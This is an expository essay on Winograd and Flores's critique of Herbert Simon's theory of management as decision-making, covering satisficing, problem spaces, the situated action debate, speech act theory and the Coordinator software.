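# Winograd and Flores against Herbert Simon: management as commitment, not decision-making

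## Herbert Simon's theory of decisions and the book that opposed it

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist and one of the founders of research on artificial intelligence (AI). He held that managing an organization is at its core making decisions, and that deciding means selecting one of many possible courses of action. He won the 1978 Nobel memorial prize in economics for his research on decision-making inside economic organizations (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Studies of Decision-Making Lead to Prize in Economics*, 1978). The computer scientist Terry Winograd and the former Chilean minister Fernando Flores rejected his account in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). They argued that managers' work is mostly resolving unclear situations, which they do by creating and maintaining commitments in conversation. They also warned about decision support systems,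 interactive programs meant to help managers with decisions that no fixed procedure fully covers. Simon had applied much the same theory to managers and to computer programs, so the dispute is about both.

### The critics and their vocabulary

Terry Winograd made his name in the kind of AI that he later criticized. Around 1970 he wrote SHRDLU, a program that answered typed English questions about a simulated world of toy blocks and moved them on command. Riegler's *Konstruierte Illusionen*, a German study of the 1986 book, traces Winograd's change of mind to a later failure. He tried to design a language for representing knowledge that would build meaning from syntax, and found that no programmer could foresee all the cases. He then came under the influence of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of AI.

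Fernando Flores came to the subject from government. According to his and Winograd's preface, he directed state-owned corporations and served as minister of economics and of finance under Salvador Allende between 1970 and 1973. He also helped lead Cybersyn, a large project that applied cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, to practical problems of management. He and the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer meant to use its computer system to plan and steer Chile's economy in real time, but the coup of 1973 ended the project before it was complete.

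Winograd and Flores called the view they opposed "the rationalistic tradition". On this view, to act intelligently is to represent a situation as objects with definite properties and then apply general rules to conclude what to do. Riegler notes that they accepted this as a fair description of some formal situations. But they denied that it describes human thinking in general.

Two of their other terms are central to their argument. The first is the background, the shared practices and assumptions against which a situation makes sense to someone. A manager who says "we need somebody at that desk by Monday" assumes that this person can do the job, expects to be paid and will turn up in person, along with many other things nobody would think to write down. Winograd and Flores held that people can never make all such assumptions explicit. They drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg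 Gadamer, who held that people can interpret things only because they have prejudices, in the literal sense of judgments made beforehand.

A breakdown is any interruption of smooth activity, welcome or unwelcome, that makes something stand out as needing attention. Someone typing a letter thinks about the letter, not the keyboard. If the "e" key sticks, the typist notices a keyboard with a faulty key, perhaps some dirt under it and perhaps a guarantee. Winograd and Flores hold that the kinds of objects and properties the rationalistic tradition starts from appear in breakdowns like this.

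### What Simon meant by a decision

In *Administrative Behavior*, a book from the 1940s that he reissued fifty years later with its original text intact, Simon (1997) observed that at any moment a person could physically do many things but does only one of them. He called whatever process narrows the many to the one a choice or a decision, whether or not it is conscious. A typist who hits the right key by reflex has made a selection in this sense, whereas on Winograd and Flores's account the typist is not aware of the key at all until it sticks. Managers often act without deliberating, but this is no objection to Simon, who said so himself and whose definition covers such actions.

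In Simon's account, a decision is based on a set of premises. Some are values, statements of what ought to be achieved, and some are facts about the world. Suppose a storekeeper must never run out of bolts. The shop has forty left, sells ten a day and waits four days for a delivery. The conclusion that the storekeeper should order today follows only from the value and the facts together. As Spender (2024) points out in *Simon and Knight*, Simon insisted that the proper unit of analysis was the premise, not the whole decision. Spender also quotes Simon's later statement that reasoning can start only once it has premises. Trying to justify those premises by logic alone only leads to further premises that need the same justification.

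Simon came to these ideas through a puzzle about playgrounds. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled a field study of 1934–35 in Milwaukee, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's recreation program together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the program's objectives, and neither seemed to want the other's territory. Yet they quarrelled continually over how much money should go to maintaining the grounds and how much to supervising the children's play. According to Simon's economics textbooks, they should have balanced the return on the last dollar spent on each, but nobody could measure those returns. Even before they compared budgets, the two men differed over what a playground was. The public works man thought of it as a green space in a crowded city, and the recreation man thought of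 it as a place where children played together under adult guidance.

Simon argued that when people cannot connect an organization's overall goal with particular actions, they judge by some nearer goal that they can connect with them. He called this subgoal identification. The goal they pick depends on their experience and position, and sometimes, he added, on self-interest. He and a colleague, Dearborn, later found the same thing among business executives who had read a single case study of a company. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw sales as its main problem, while manufacturing executives saw internal organization as the main problem.

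### Why people settle for good enough

Economists of the time usually assumed that a decision-maker finds the best option. Simon argued in the lecture that to do this, a person must know every available alternative, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how they value those consequences now and will value them later, and be able to compare them all on a single scale, however different they are.

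He had already put the point formally in 1955, when Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, broke a choice down into its elements. There is a set *A* of possible actions and, inside it, a smaller set that the person actually considers. There is a set *S* of outcomes. Each outcome *s* has a pay-off *V(s)*, and each action *a* has a probability *P*ₐ*(s)* of leading to it. One standard rule then says to take the action with the highest expected pay-off:

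max over *a* of Σ *V(s)* · *P*ₐ*(s)*

Simon objected that there was no evidence that people make such calculations, or could, in real choices of any complexity. He admitted that his own alternative rested at the time on everyday observation. By 1978 he could cite field studies of how particular companies had reached particular decisions, though he still complained that too few people did such work.

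Simon used the term "bounded rationality" to describe how people choose with limited knowledge, time and computing power, and so in general cannot find the best option. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) argued that a perfectly rational agent's behavior would reveal only what its surroundings required, and nothing about the agent's own mind. He thought these limits were what gave a science of administration something to discover.

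Simon replaced the best option with a satisfactory one. He simplified the pay-off so that *V(s)* is 1 if an outcome is good enough and 0 if not. The chooser sets a standard, looks at alternatives as they turn up, and takes the first that meets it. Simon called this satisficing. His example was a house seller who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. He had several answers to the objection that this rule treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, though the second is plainly better. One was that offers often come one at a time, and the seller may have to answer the first before hearing the next.

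Hiring works in much the same way. Suppose a manager has three candidates to interview, who would score 55, 72 and 90, in that order, and the standard is 70. A satisficer rejects the first, hires the second and never meets the third. A maximizer interviews all three and hires the one who scores 90.

The satisficer gives up 18 points and saves an interview. If the candidate who scored 90 had come first, both would have hired that person, the satisficer after one interview and the maximizer after three. Over all six possible orders, the satisficer gets an average score of 81 after an average of one and a third interviews, while the maximizer always gets 90 after three.

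The two managers differ more in what they have to know than in these results. The satisficer needs a standard and a way to tell whether the candidate being interviewed meets it, and does not need to know how many others have applied or how good they are. The maximizer needs the whole list of candidates and a score for each on a common scale, and the earlier candidates must still be available at the end.

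A more economical maximizer would ask whether the third interview is worth holding. Suppose the manager can go back to the candidate who scored 72, and believes the third is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. The chance of an improvement is then 28 percent, and the average improvement, if there is one, is 14 points. The interview is worth 0.28 × 14, or about 4 points, and the manager should hold it only if it costs less than that. The economist George Stigler developed a theory of search along these lines in 1961. Simon had shown the same equivalence five years earlier but did not think it described people, because they would have to estimate the costs and returns of searching in a situation already too complicated for them.

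Simon took from psychology the finding that standards such as the 70 used here change with experience. They rise when good alternatives are plentiful and fall when they are scarce, so a manager who held out for 95 and saw only these three candidates would presumably lower the standard. Simon allowed that, in the long run, a standard that adjusts this way might lead to the same choices as optimizing with the costs of search included.

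### Organizations and the division of deciding

In Simon's theory, large organizations exist because individual minds are limited. Organizations split a decision among specialists, replace vague overall goals with measurable subgoals, and coordinate the pieces through communication and authority. In Simon's terms, an organization supplies its members with premises for their decisions. He gives the example of a battle, where the machine gunner does the fighting but the major has more influence on the outcome, because the major decides where the gunner will stand and what the objective is. The gunner still makes many decisions, but they start from premises that someone else has set.

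Employment extends the idea to work that nobody can specify in advance. An employer who hires a secretary does not yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary does not much mind which they are. The secretary therefore agrees to let the employer supply that premise later, within limits. Simon used this to explain why so much of the world's work is done by employees rather than under contracts for particular services.

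In *The New Science of Management Decision*, Simon (1960) distinguished programmed from non-programmed decisions. Programmed decisions recur so often that an organization can settle on a fixed method for making them, as when a warehouse reorders stock by formula. Non-programmed decisions, such as whether to open a factory abroad, are new, poorly structured or unusually important, and no ready-made procedure fits them. Simon thought of the two as ends of a range.

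He also helped to move decisions toward the programmed end. With three colleagues, he studied how a factory facing uncertain demand should balance steady production against the cost of holding stock. The full problem required too much computation to solve. But if all the costs are quadratic, the best rule is a simple linear one that needs only the expected value of future sales. This rule is optimal for the simplified problem and may be satisfactory for the real one.

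In the same 1960 book Simon divided decision-making into three phases. Intelligence means finding out that something calls for a decision, design means inventing or working out possible courses of action, and choice means selecting one. *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems* (Pomerol and Adam, 2008) lists a fourth, review. For the manager with the empty desk, intelligence might be noticing that invoices are going out late, and design might produce three options: advertise the post, promote someone, or share out the work. The interviews come after both phases. Simon's scheme therefore covers more than picking from a list, and any fair criticism of it has to address the first two phases too.

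### From search to automation

For decisions without a ready procedure, Simon relied on heuristic search, which is guided by rules of thumb that usually help but guarantee nothing. Chess was his early example. He estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. No player examines them all. White thinks of some clearly won positions, picks a move that seems to lead toward one, and checks how Black might reply. If Black has a way out, White drops the move and tries another. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions and needed fewer than 100 variations in each. Two positions are a small sample, and he called the estimate rough, but the gap is about twenty-two orders of magnitude, so even a large error would leave players examining a tiny fraction of the variations.

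A program can work the same way. It needs a starting state, a goal, and a problem space, which is the set of possible states and actions it searches. In the early 1960s Simon and Allen Newell presented the General Problem Solver, which compared the current state with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. SHRDLU also had to find a series of moves from the current arrangement of blocks to the one the user asked for. Winograd and Flores later objected that someone has to define the problem space before any search can begin.

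If a manager's hard decisions are searches of this kind, a good enough search program could make them. Simon drew that conclusion in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). Talbott (1995), in *Thoughts on a Group Support System*, quotes his claim on page 47 that heuristic programming would soon provide the technological means "to automate all management decisions". Riegler cites a broader prediction Simon made the same year, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985, machines were still nowhere near able to do so.

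The missed date does not refute Simon's theory, since he might have been too early. But the forecast explains why Winograd and Flores, two critics of AI, took up a theory of organizations. Simon had based the forecast on a description of what managers do, and if that description left out an essential part of the job, faster search would not supply the missing part. Winograd and Flores took up the description in their eleventh chapter, "Management and conversation".

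## Why choosing among alternatives is only part of deciding

Winograd and Flores objected that Simon's theory leaves out what has to happen before a search through alternatives can start, though they did not deny that people sometimes search as he described. In the first two sections of their eleventh chapter, they argued that a search needs a set of alternatives, and that such a set exists only for someone who already understands the situation in a certain way. Simon dropped the demand that people evaluate all the alternatives, but he still took the set for granted. Managers often have to ask what needs to be done before they have any such understanding, so a theory of search explains at most a late stage of deciding.

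Simon had an answer to every step, and some of his answers came before the book.

### Where the alternatives come from

Anyone who models hiring as a search knows before the first interview that the possible actions are to hire the current candidate or see the next one. Winograd and Flores had this in mind when they wrote, on page 146, that bounded rationality "takes for granted a well-defined problem space". As they read Simon, a person with limited knowledge sees only part of the space, but its contents are not in doubt.

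Simon himself treated choice as only one part of deciding. His 1960 scheme put intelligence and design before it, and in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) he asked how a problem gets its structure. He listed six features of a well-structured problem, including a definite test for a solution and a space that can represent every state the solver might reach or consider. He showed that even the standard examples lack some of these features. Chess players, for example, rely on rough evaluations of their moves and have to redefine the problem whenever the opponent does something unexpected. Simon concluded that problems are rarely well structured until somebody has prepared them.

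Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. Nobody could list in advance all the materials an architect might consider, and Simon's own attempt included ice and camel hides. The architect starts with little more than the client's needs and a budget. Thinking about the house brings to mind its structure, which brings to mind the utilities, which bring to mind a heating system. The architect only then recalls that the heating must keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside. This is a well-structured problem until something in the drawings reminds the architect of another requirement and the problem changes.

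Simon thought a machine could work the same way by alternating between two processes. A program like the General Problem Solver would work on the problem as it currently stood, and a second process would detect familiar features, retrieve related information from memory and change the problem space accordingly. He saw no need for a new kind of mechanism, though he admitted that existing programs lacked the large memory this would require. In a footnote he said that Winograd's SHRDLU did not have this difficulty because its description of the toy blocks was complete and accurate.

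In an organization, other people can supply design requirements that an architect would otherwise have to remember. Simon quoted an account from 1923 of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The naval constructors drew an approximate shape and then consulted the heads of engineering, ordnance, torpedoes and other departments in turn, each of whom added requirements. About fourteen departments took part and settled their conflicts at round-table conferences. Simon treated the experts as a memory shared among many people. The account also describes people reaching agreements, which is how Winograd and Flores thought organizations work.

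So Simon had rejected the assumption of a fixed problem space thirteen years before Winograd and Flores attributed it to him. But the same paper helps their case, because Simon granted in it that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. He granted this even though he and Newell had disputed critics' claim that structuring a problem is the real work of solving it. They had replied that, if this were true, a person given several tasks of the same kind would find only the first one a problem, because its structure would serve for the rest.

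The reply works better for laboratory puzzles than for management, because in a laboratory the experimenter guarantees that the next task is of the same kind. A manager who has filled ten vacancies knows how to fill an eleventh, but still has to find out whether it needs filling.

### For whom the alternatives exist

"It is not clear for what observer this space of alternatives exists," Winograd and Flores continued. Someone who studies a manager can always describe the situation as a set of alternatives with various properties, but they draw on their own background to divide the whole situation into distinct alternatives. Programmers have to do the same before their program can run.

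Suppose a researcher reports that a manager chose to hire someone rather than promote a colleague or share out the work. Perhaps the manager never thought of the other two options and just telephoned a former employee who was looking for a job. Simon's broad definition of a decision covers the telephone call, but it also covers every other action, so calling it a decision doesn't show that the manager looked for alternatives. To show that, Simon needs his narrower theory, in which people represent alternatives and test them, and evidence of what the manager had in mind.

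Simon's 1973 paper draws on Walter Reitman's study of a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue. The composer started with hardly any constraint except that the result had to be a fugue, and generated the others along the way, so Reitman did not have to invent them. The study shows that a problem space can be more than an observer's description, though it does not show that managers work in the same way.

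Simon also accepted that people's understanding shapes the problems they see. A problem solver, he wrote, perceives only "the external stimulus filtered through its own preconceptions", which tend to preserve the existing formulation of the problem. Winograd and Flores took a similar idea from Gadamer. But Simon thought preconceptions were programs and data stored in memory, which a designer could in principle write down. Winograd and Flores denied that anyone could write them down in full.

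### Irresolution and resolution

According to Winograd and Flores, the question "What needs to be done?" arises in a breakdown. They called the resulting hesitation "irresolution" and the process that ends it in a commitment to act "resolution."

A manager in irresolution does not yet know what would settle the matter. A manager choosing between two job candidates does know, because hiring either one would settle it. That manager may be uncertain how each candidate would perform, or may know both well and still be undecided. Simon's formal scheme of 1955 represents uncertainty with probabilities and could represent indecision with equal pay-offs. It cannot represent irresolution, because it starts from the set of actions *A*, which a manager in irresolution does not yet have.

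Winograd and Flores held that people who are irresolute always lean in some direction from the start. When a clerk leaves, for example, everyone thinks first of hiring another. That may be sensible, but it may also keep them from noticing other possibilities.

Choice is the selection of one option from several known ones. It can lead to a resolution, but Flores and Juan Ludlow argued in 1980 that it often plays no part. Sometimes, they wrote, people can specify what they still need to find out. At other times they reach a resolution only after long hesitation or debate. People choose between alternatives only in some cases, and rank them by some measure even less often. Flores and Ludlow gave no figures, so this is an impression, though Flores had experience running state companies. They accused management science of a "permanent blindness" for treating resolution and choice as the same thing.

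The vacancy shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that just before the three interviews somebody traces one of the late invoices and finds that it took twelve days. It spent one day on the desk of the clerk who has since left and eleven days waiting for a sales manager to approve a discount. Even a perfect clerk would save at most one day in twelve, so hiring the candidate who would score 90 instead of the one who would score 72 would hardly speed up invoicing. Since the vacancy was not the problem, the firm might hire nobody. It might instead abolish the approval and share out the clerk's work, or drop the product that needs so many special prices.

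Simon can describe a good deal of this. Finding the eleven days is what he calls intelligence, and thinking of a new rule for discounts is what he calls design. On his 1973 account, the approval date on the invoice could remind the manager of something that changes the problem space. But his theory does not predict whether the manager will look at the invoice or only at the candidates. To predict that, Simon would need to know what is in the manager's memory and what would trigger it. Winograd and Flores cannot predict it either, but they identified the step and argued that a theory of management should treat it as central.

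Winograd and Flores went too far, though, in confining search to a late stage. Someone tracing the invoice may already be searching, checking one possible cause of delay after another. Simon's architect goes back and forth between solving a problem and changing it, and the manager may do the same.

### Simon's reply and the answers to it

Simon answered the book directly seven years later. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) challenged a loose group of views known by that name. Proponents held that people respond to their concrete situation, and that researchers cannot explain this by treating the mind as a system that manipulates symbols. Vera and Simon counted Winograd and Flores among the first to take this position, though Winograd and Flores had not called it situated action.

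They quoted the passage on the problem space at length and called it "a misrepresentation of the bounded rationality approach". They complained that Winograd and Flores had ignored extensive work on programs that keep revising their description of a problem and the alternatives available. They were right that Simon had never assumed a fixed space. But one of the two works they cited against the passage dates from 1990, and several of the programs they then described are also more recent than Winograd and Flores's book. They did not directly answer the question about the observer, though it was in the passage they quoted.

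One of Vera and Simon's examples was Phoenix, a program that fights simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. A central planner sends out bulldozers. If the wind changes and a bulldozer has to retreat, the program revises its response by working out new actions or selecting a different plan. But Phoenix takes its plans from a library, and nothing in their description suggests that it could evaluate whether a fire was worth fighting.

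Another example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A program can solve it without storing a plan. It looks for the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg and moves it if it can. Otherwise it turns to the largest disk in the way. If somebody rearranges the disks halfway through, the program carries on from the new position. Vera and Simon showed with this example that a program can use symbols and still respond directly to its situation. But the puzzle comes with its disks, pegs and goal, so the program never has to work out what the problem is.

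Vera and Simon also explained breakdowns in their own way. An experienced driver follows the road without thinking about the steering wheel. They represented this skill as a simple rule: if the road curves to the left, turn left. When something goes wrong, the driver's representation expands to include the details needed for diagnosis and repair. On this view, the typist with the sticking key had a representation of the keyboard all along and became aware of it only when the key stuck. People's reports of their experience cannot refute this, because people may have representations they are not aware of. Vera and Simon showed that a mind could work in this way, but they did not show that human minds do.

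Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, a reply with the same main title, conceded that the programs of the time could construct a problem space or a set of alternatives, but held that they could not go beyond their "prestored ontologies", the categories their designers had given them. A hiring program whose only categories are candidates, skills and salaries could revise its list forever without revealing that discounts need approval. A programmer could add that category, but would first have to know that it mattered.

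Clancey's objection is strongest against programs whose categories people write by hand, and even in 1993 not every program was like that. Vera and Simon described a version of Navlab, a robot vehicle, whose neural network learned to follow roads by matching camera images with a human driver's steering. They thought the network was symbolic but gave no argument for this. Clancey thought it was clearly a different kind of mechanism from the one in Newell and Simon's work on problem solving. If he was right, the limit he described applied to one way of building programs, not to computers in general.

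Clancey also argued that a symbolic model can describe and even reproduce patterns in people's behavior without being the mechanism that produces them in people. This is close to Winograd and Flores's question about the observer. Vera and Simon had stressed that researchers had simulated complex human behavior with symbols. Clancey replied that one can model anything symbolically, and asked what people could do that the programs could not.

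Vera and Simon also criticized the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) had proposed an alternative to the view that plans come before actions and prescribe them in detail. Her best-known example was a canoeist who plans a route through rapids but relies on skill once in the water. Vera and Simon objected that experienced canoeists do roughly follow their route and return to it after avoiding an obstacle. They added that most plans are strategies that make each step depend on the current situation. In *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993), Suchman answered that plans exist as products of action and resources for it, but do not control it. The two sides could agree about nearly everything an onlooker would see the canoeist do, but they disagreed about whether the plan produces those actions.

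Winograd and Flores's claim that Simon assumed a fixed set of alternatives fails. Their claim that alternatives depend on somebody's understanding holds, and Simon largely shared it. Their claim that people often have to work out what the problem is also holds, although Simon had said this too and had proposed a mechanism for it. It is still disputed whether stored symbols can capture the understanding that people bring to such situations. Neither puzzles nor robot vehicles could settle that for managers.

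### What field research on organizations found

Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), in *Opening up Decision Making*, reviewed three decades of research on how organizations decide, much of which had followed Simon's sequence of phases. Researchers typically started from an action, such as the purchase of a computer, assumed that somebody had decided on it, and interviewed people about the steps that led there. The review cites Schwenk's suggestion that such interviews may themselves produce the tidy phases, because interviewers may ask about one phase after another and people may remember events as more logical than they were. If so, Winograd and Flores's worry about the observer applies to some of the evidence for Simon's scheme. Researchers can test Schwenk's suggestion by following events as they happen, as the review recommends.

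Langley and colleagues also doubted that people define a problem first and solve it afterwards. They quoted the philosopher John Dewey, who held that people learn exactly what their problem is at the moment they find a way out of it. One firm's managers were worried about its costs, its employees' job security, its lack of diversification and the quality of its customer service. They turned these four problems into one when they found a solution that resolved them all, which was for the firm to take over some customer services itself. This gave it a new line of business and more control over quality, and surplus employees could move there instead of losing their jobs.

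Simon explained such insights as recognition. He thought experts see something familiar and retrieve what they know about it. Langley and colleagues countered by asking what Edwin Land had recognized when he invented the instant camera. Land was on vacation in 1943 when his three-year-old daughter asked why she could not see the picture he had just taken, and by his own account he had worked out the camera within an hour. Simon could have pointed to everything Land already knew about optics and chemistry. Land's story is weak evidence for either side, because he was describing his own inspiration and the account was published almost thirty years later.

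The review proposed studying issues instead of isolated decisions, because an issue can outlast several decisions about it. The chemical company Du Pont considered and rejected a structure of separate divisions three times before adopting it in 1921. By then its managers had known of the alternative for some time, so the delay was not due to a failure to find it. Simon could say that the premises of the decision had changed, but to explain why, a researcher has to look at what else was happening in the company.

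Some of these findings also pose a problem for Winograd and Flores. An executive quoted in the review said, "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors." Usually, he said, someone sums up a position that has been developing, and the others nod or state their conditions. Langley and colleagues also retold an anecdote about another large car company, whose top managers hired consultants to find out who had decided to introduce a major new model. Langley and colleagues thought it possible that nobody had. One person might have made a clay model and another worked out the engineering, with thousands of small steps after that. Resolution ends in a commitment by definition, so if organizations can act without any clear commitment, it does not describe everything they do. To defend their account, Winograd and Flores would have to show that there are commitments in the nods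 and small approvals that nobody remembers as decisions.

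## Management as making and keeping commitments

According to Winograd and Flores, people end their irresolution by making commitments through speech. A manager who closes a meeting with "Get two temps in by Monday" has made a request, and the colleague who answers "Will do" has made a promise. Neither needs to have compared alternatives. Later in their eleventh chapter, Winograd and Flores describe organizations as networks of such acts.

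### What people do by speaking

They took this view of language from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out some twenty years earlier that many ordinary sentences are not mainly true or false. If someone says "I will see you tomorrow", the listener mainly cares whether the speaker turns up. Flores and Ludlow explained the theory to designers of office systems in a 1980 paper, which Fick and Sprague published in the conference proceedings *Decision Support Systems*. Flores and Ludlow stressed that even a plain statement of fact commits the speaker to something. Anyone who says it is raining in Boston has to be able to give grounds for it, or other people may stop taking them seriously.

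John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, turned Austin's idea into a theory. He separated what an utterance is about, its propositional content, from what the speaker does with it, its illocutionary force. "You will finish the invoices today" can be a prediction or an order with the same content. If the invoices are unfinished tonight, a speaker who made a prediction was wrong, while one who gave an order can complain.

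Searle sorted these acts into five classes, which Winograd (1987) set out in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*. Assertives commit the speaker to the truth of a statement, such as "The invoices are late." In directives, the speaker tries to get the listener to do something, as in "Please send them today." Commissives commit the speaker to a future action, as in "I'll send them by four." Declarations make something true because the right person says it, as when an employer says "You're hired." Expressives, such as apologies, convey how the speaker feels about something.

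The theory relies mainly on directives, in which the speaker tries to get the listener to do something in the future, and commissives, in which the speaker commits to doing something. Both succeed if the world comes to match the words, whereas an assertive succeeds if it describes the world accurately. Questions count as directives because the speaker is requesting an answer. By making a promise, the speaker takes on an obligation and conveys an intention to meet it. For both directives and commissives, the listener needs to know when and where the action should happen, and Flores and Ludlow warned that vagueness about this can cause trouble.

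People can make requests and promises without special words. "It's cold in here" may be a remark or a request to close the window. Flores, Graves and colleagues noted in *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* (1988) that a promise may be a nod, "You're the boss" or, in some settings, a silence that both people understand.

### Organizations as networks of requests and promises

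Flores and Ludlow claimed that organizations "exist as networks of directives and commissives". Their example was a company that sells books by mail. A customer writes a letter asking for a book and telling the company to charge it to the customer's account. One employee opens the letter, another sends the book and the invoice, and a third orders more copies from the publisher. The company also uses standard forms, credit rules and stock levels to prepare for breakdowns it has met before.

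Flores and Ludlow saw the division of labor as an inherited way of coping with breakdowns that people expect. Simon explained it by the limits of individual minds. Both explanations may be right, but when a book fails to arrive, Simon would ask what information or instructions somebody lacked, while Flores and Ludlow would ask who had requested what from whom, and who had not answered.

They then described managers as people who create commitments, take care of them and initiate new ones within the organization. They admitted that this sounds simplistic, since managers also negotiate, speak in public and start businesses, but argued that all these activities reduce to the same basic kinds of commitment. However, they had already said that every utterance expresses a commitment, so anything a manager says fits this description. Simon's broad definition of a decision has the same weakness.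 Neither definition is enough to show that commitments, or decisions, are what matters most in a manager's job.

Flores and Ludlow turned to Henry Mintzberg's *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973) for evidence about what managers do. Mintzberg had observed five chief executives for a week each. As Flores and Ludlow summarized such research, managers spend their days in many short interactions, most lasting between two and twenty minutes, and much prefer talking to writing. This is hard to reconcile with the image of a manager studying complex alternatives alone.

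This evidence can be reconciled with Simon's view that people in organizations get the premises of their decisions from one another. An executive on a five-minute telephone call may be collecting facts, or may be asking for something and getting a promise, and the length of the call does not show which. To find out, a researcher would have to classify what people said, and even then five chief executives would be a small and unusual sample.

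### The Johnson bid

Flores and Ludlow used a three-turn conversation to show how to classify it. A manager tells a subordinate manager that he needs the cost estimate for the Johnson construction bid early next Friday. The subordinate says OK, offers to have it ready at noon and asks if that is all right. The manager says yes.

The manager's opening statement mentions only a need, but it is an order for the subordinate to supply the estimate. The time is "early next Friday", and the place is unstated but presumably the manager's office. The subordinate's "OK" is a promise. The offer of noon is harder to classify. It may be a polite request for a more exact time, or a counter-offer that politely refuses to deliver at eight in the morning. Flores and Ludlow remarked that the speakers themselves usually have no such difficulty. Once the manager says yes, the subordinate has promised the estimate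 and the manager has agreed to receive it at noon.

They called a sequence like this a conversation for action. Winograd drew it as a diagram of possible states and the moves between them. Applied to the Johnson bid, the main moves are these:

| What has just happened | What the manager can do | What the subordinate can do |
|---|---|---|
| The manager has made a request | Withdraw it | Promise, decline or make a counter-offer |
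| The subordinate has made a counter-offer | Accept it, make another or withdraw the request | Withdraw the counter-offer |
| The subordinate has promised | Withdraw the request | Report that the work is done, or cancel the promise |
| The subordinate has reported that the work is done | Accept the report or reject it | Wait for the answer |

Either can also propose new terms along the way. Many moves are made without saying anything. For example, if the manager takes the estimate and says nothing more, the subordinate will assume it was acceptable.

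A conversation is complete when both people recognize that neither is waiting for the other, even if nobody got what they asked for. If Johnson drops the project on Wednesday and the manager withdraws the request, the conversation is complete without an estimate. If the subordinate delivers an estimate on Friday that leaves out labor costs, the manager can reject it, and the promise is outstanding again. The two may discover only then that they meant different things by "cost estimate". Winograd held that the conditions for satisfying a request are always open to interpretation, so no wording can entirely rule out such a misunderstanding.

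Not all talk at work has this form. People also have what Winograd called conversations for possibilities, in which they speculate about what they might do, and which may later lead to requests and promises. Other conversations clarify what a request meant, or give people a shared understanding of the work, as when technicians tell each other stories about difficult repairs.

Winograd illustrated the difference with Jens Kaasbøll's study of a Norwegian hospital ward for children with respiratory problems. Every day the nurse who had given out the medicines went through the records with each of the other nurses. On one fairly quiet day this took nearly four hours. At most thirty minutes of that was effective paperwork, because the nurses kept having to wait for papers or deal with interruptions. Even in those thirty minutes they mostly talked about things they had noticed in the records, such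 as a test somebody had forgotten. A computer could compare the records faster, but the nurses might then lose the occasion for these conversations. Winograd thought designers could provide another occasion if they recognized the need.

### The Coordinator

In 1980 Flores and Ludlow imagined office terminals with special keys for requests, promises and dates. By 1988 Flores's company, Action Technologies, was selling The Coordinator, a program for personal computers. It looked like electronic mail, but instead of starting a new message, the user chose to make a request, make an offer or open a conversation for possibilities.

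Someone who chose "Request" named the recipient and a subject, then typed anything they liked under the question "What is your request?" The program next asked for optional dates for a reply, for completing the work and for a reminder. The recipient got a menu of the moves that made sense at that point, including promising, declining, making a counter-offer or saying by when they would decide. Once the recipient had promised, "Decline" disappeared from the menu, and the remaining ways forward were to report completion or to cancel. The program supplied a standard sentence for each move, and Flores and colleagues found that people often sent that sentence without adding a word.

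The program grouped messages into conversations, so users could look up who was waiting for them, whom they were waiting for, and which promises were due on a given day. At the firm with the late invoices, a clerk's paper request to approve a discount sat unnoticed for eleven days. The program would have kept it on the clerk's list of unanswered requests.

The Coordinator did not interpret what people typed. A request could be just "Noon?" if the two people often had lunch together. Flores and Ludlow had argued that no program could reconstruct commitments from written words, because commitments exist between people and not in the text. Current language models can usually recognize a request in an email, so this is less of a practical obstacle now. But a sender who picks "Request" also tells the recipient how to take the message, which a program's guess about the text would not do.

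The labels also had drawbacks. New users sometimes found the program regimented. Flores and colleagues replied that anyone could send a "free-form" message, but they conceded that this did not fully answer the complaint. When "Request" is on the menu, a message without that label looks like something other than a request, so it is hard to float an idea and see whether anyone takes it up. The words could also cause offense. The programmers who adapted The Coordinator for Italy were told to avoid the Italian for "request", because only the government "requests" and other people "invite".

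Evidence on how well the program worked is thin. Flores and colleagues said it was in widespread commercial use but published no measurements. Winograd and Flores had written in their book that people who managed large software projects with such a tool reported much higher productivity. Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, wrote that independent researchers had found users taking up some features and ignoring others as it suited them. She cited a field experiment from 1986 and a 1990 paper by Christine Bullen and John Bennett, but gave no figures. If she was right, the program may have succeeded more because people could easily adapt it than because of the theory behind it.

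### Who chooses the categories

Suchman's main objection to The Coordinator was political, because she saw it as a way of disciplining workers. Speech act theory, she argued, treats an utterance as expressing an intention the speaker already has. Researchers who study recordings of real conversations find that what a speaker means also depends on how the listener responds during the conversation. No program can follow this, so The Coordinator made people label their own intentions, and it kept a record that others could later use to hold them to account.

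Suchman drew on the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who had studied how teenagers talked about cars. Adults called them teenagers, but some called themselves hotrodders and had their own elaborate terms for cars and drivers. This let them decide who belonged and how a member should behave. Suchman concluded that whoever defines the categories gains some control over the people in them. She asked why the distinctions that office workers already used were not good enough.

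Winograd (1994) replied in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* with a story about his grandfather, who ran a small business out of his pocket, putting in what customers paid him and taking out what he owed suppliers. As the business grew, he needed proper accounts, partly because the tax authorities would not accept his memory as a record. Winograd thought large organizations likewise need standard ways of recording commitments, because people who rarely meet cannot sort out every ambiguity in person. He also denied that the theory was meant as a full account of human conversation.

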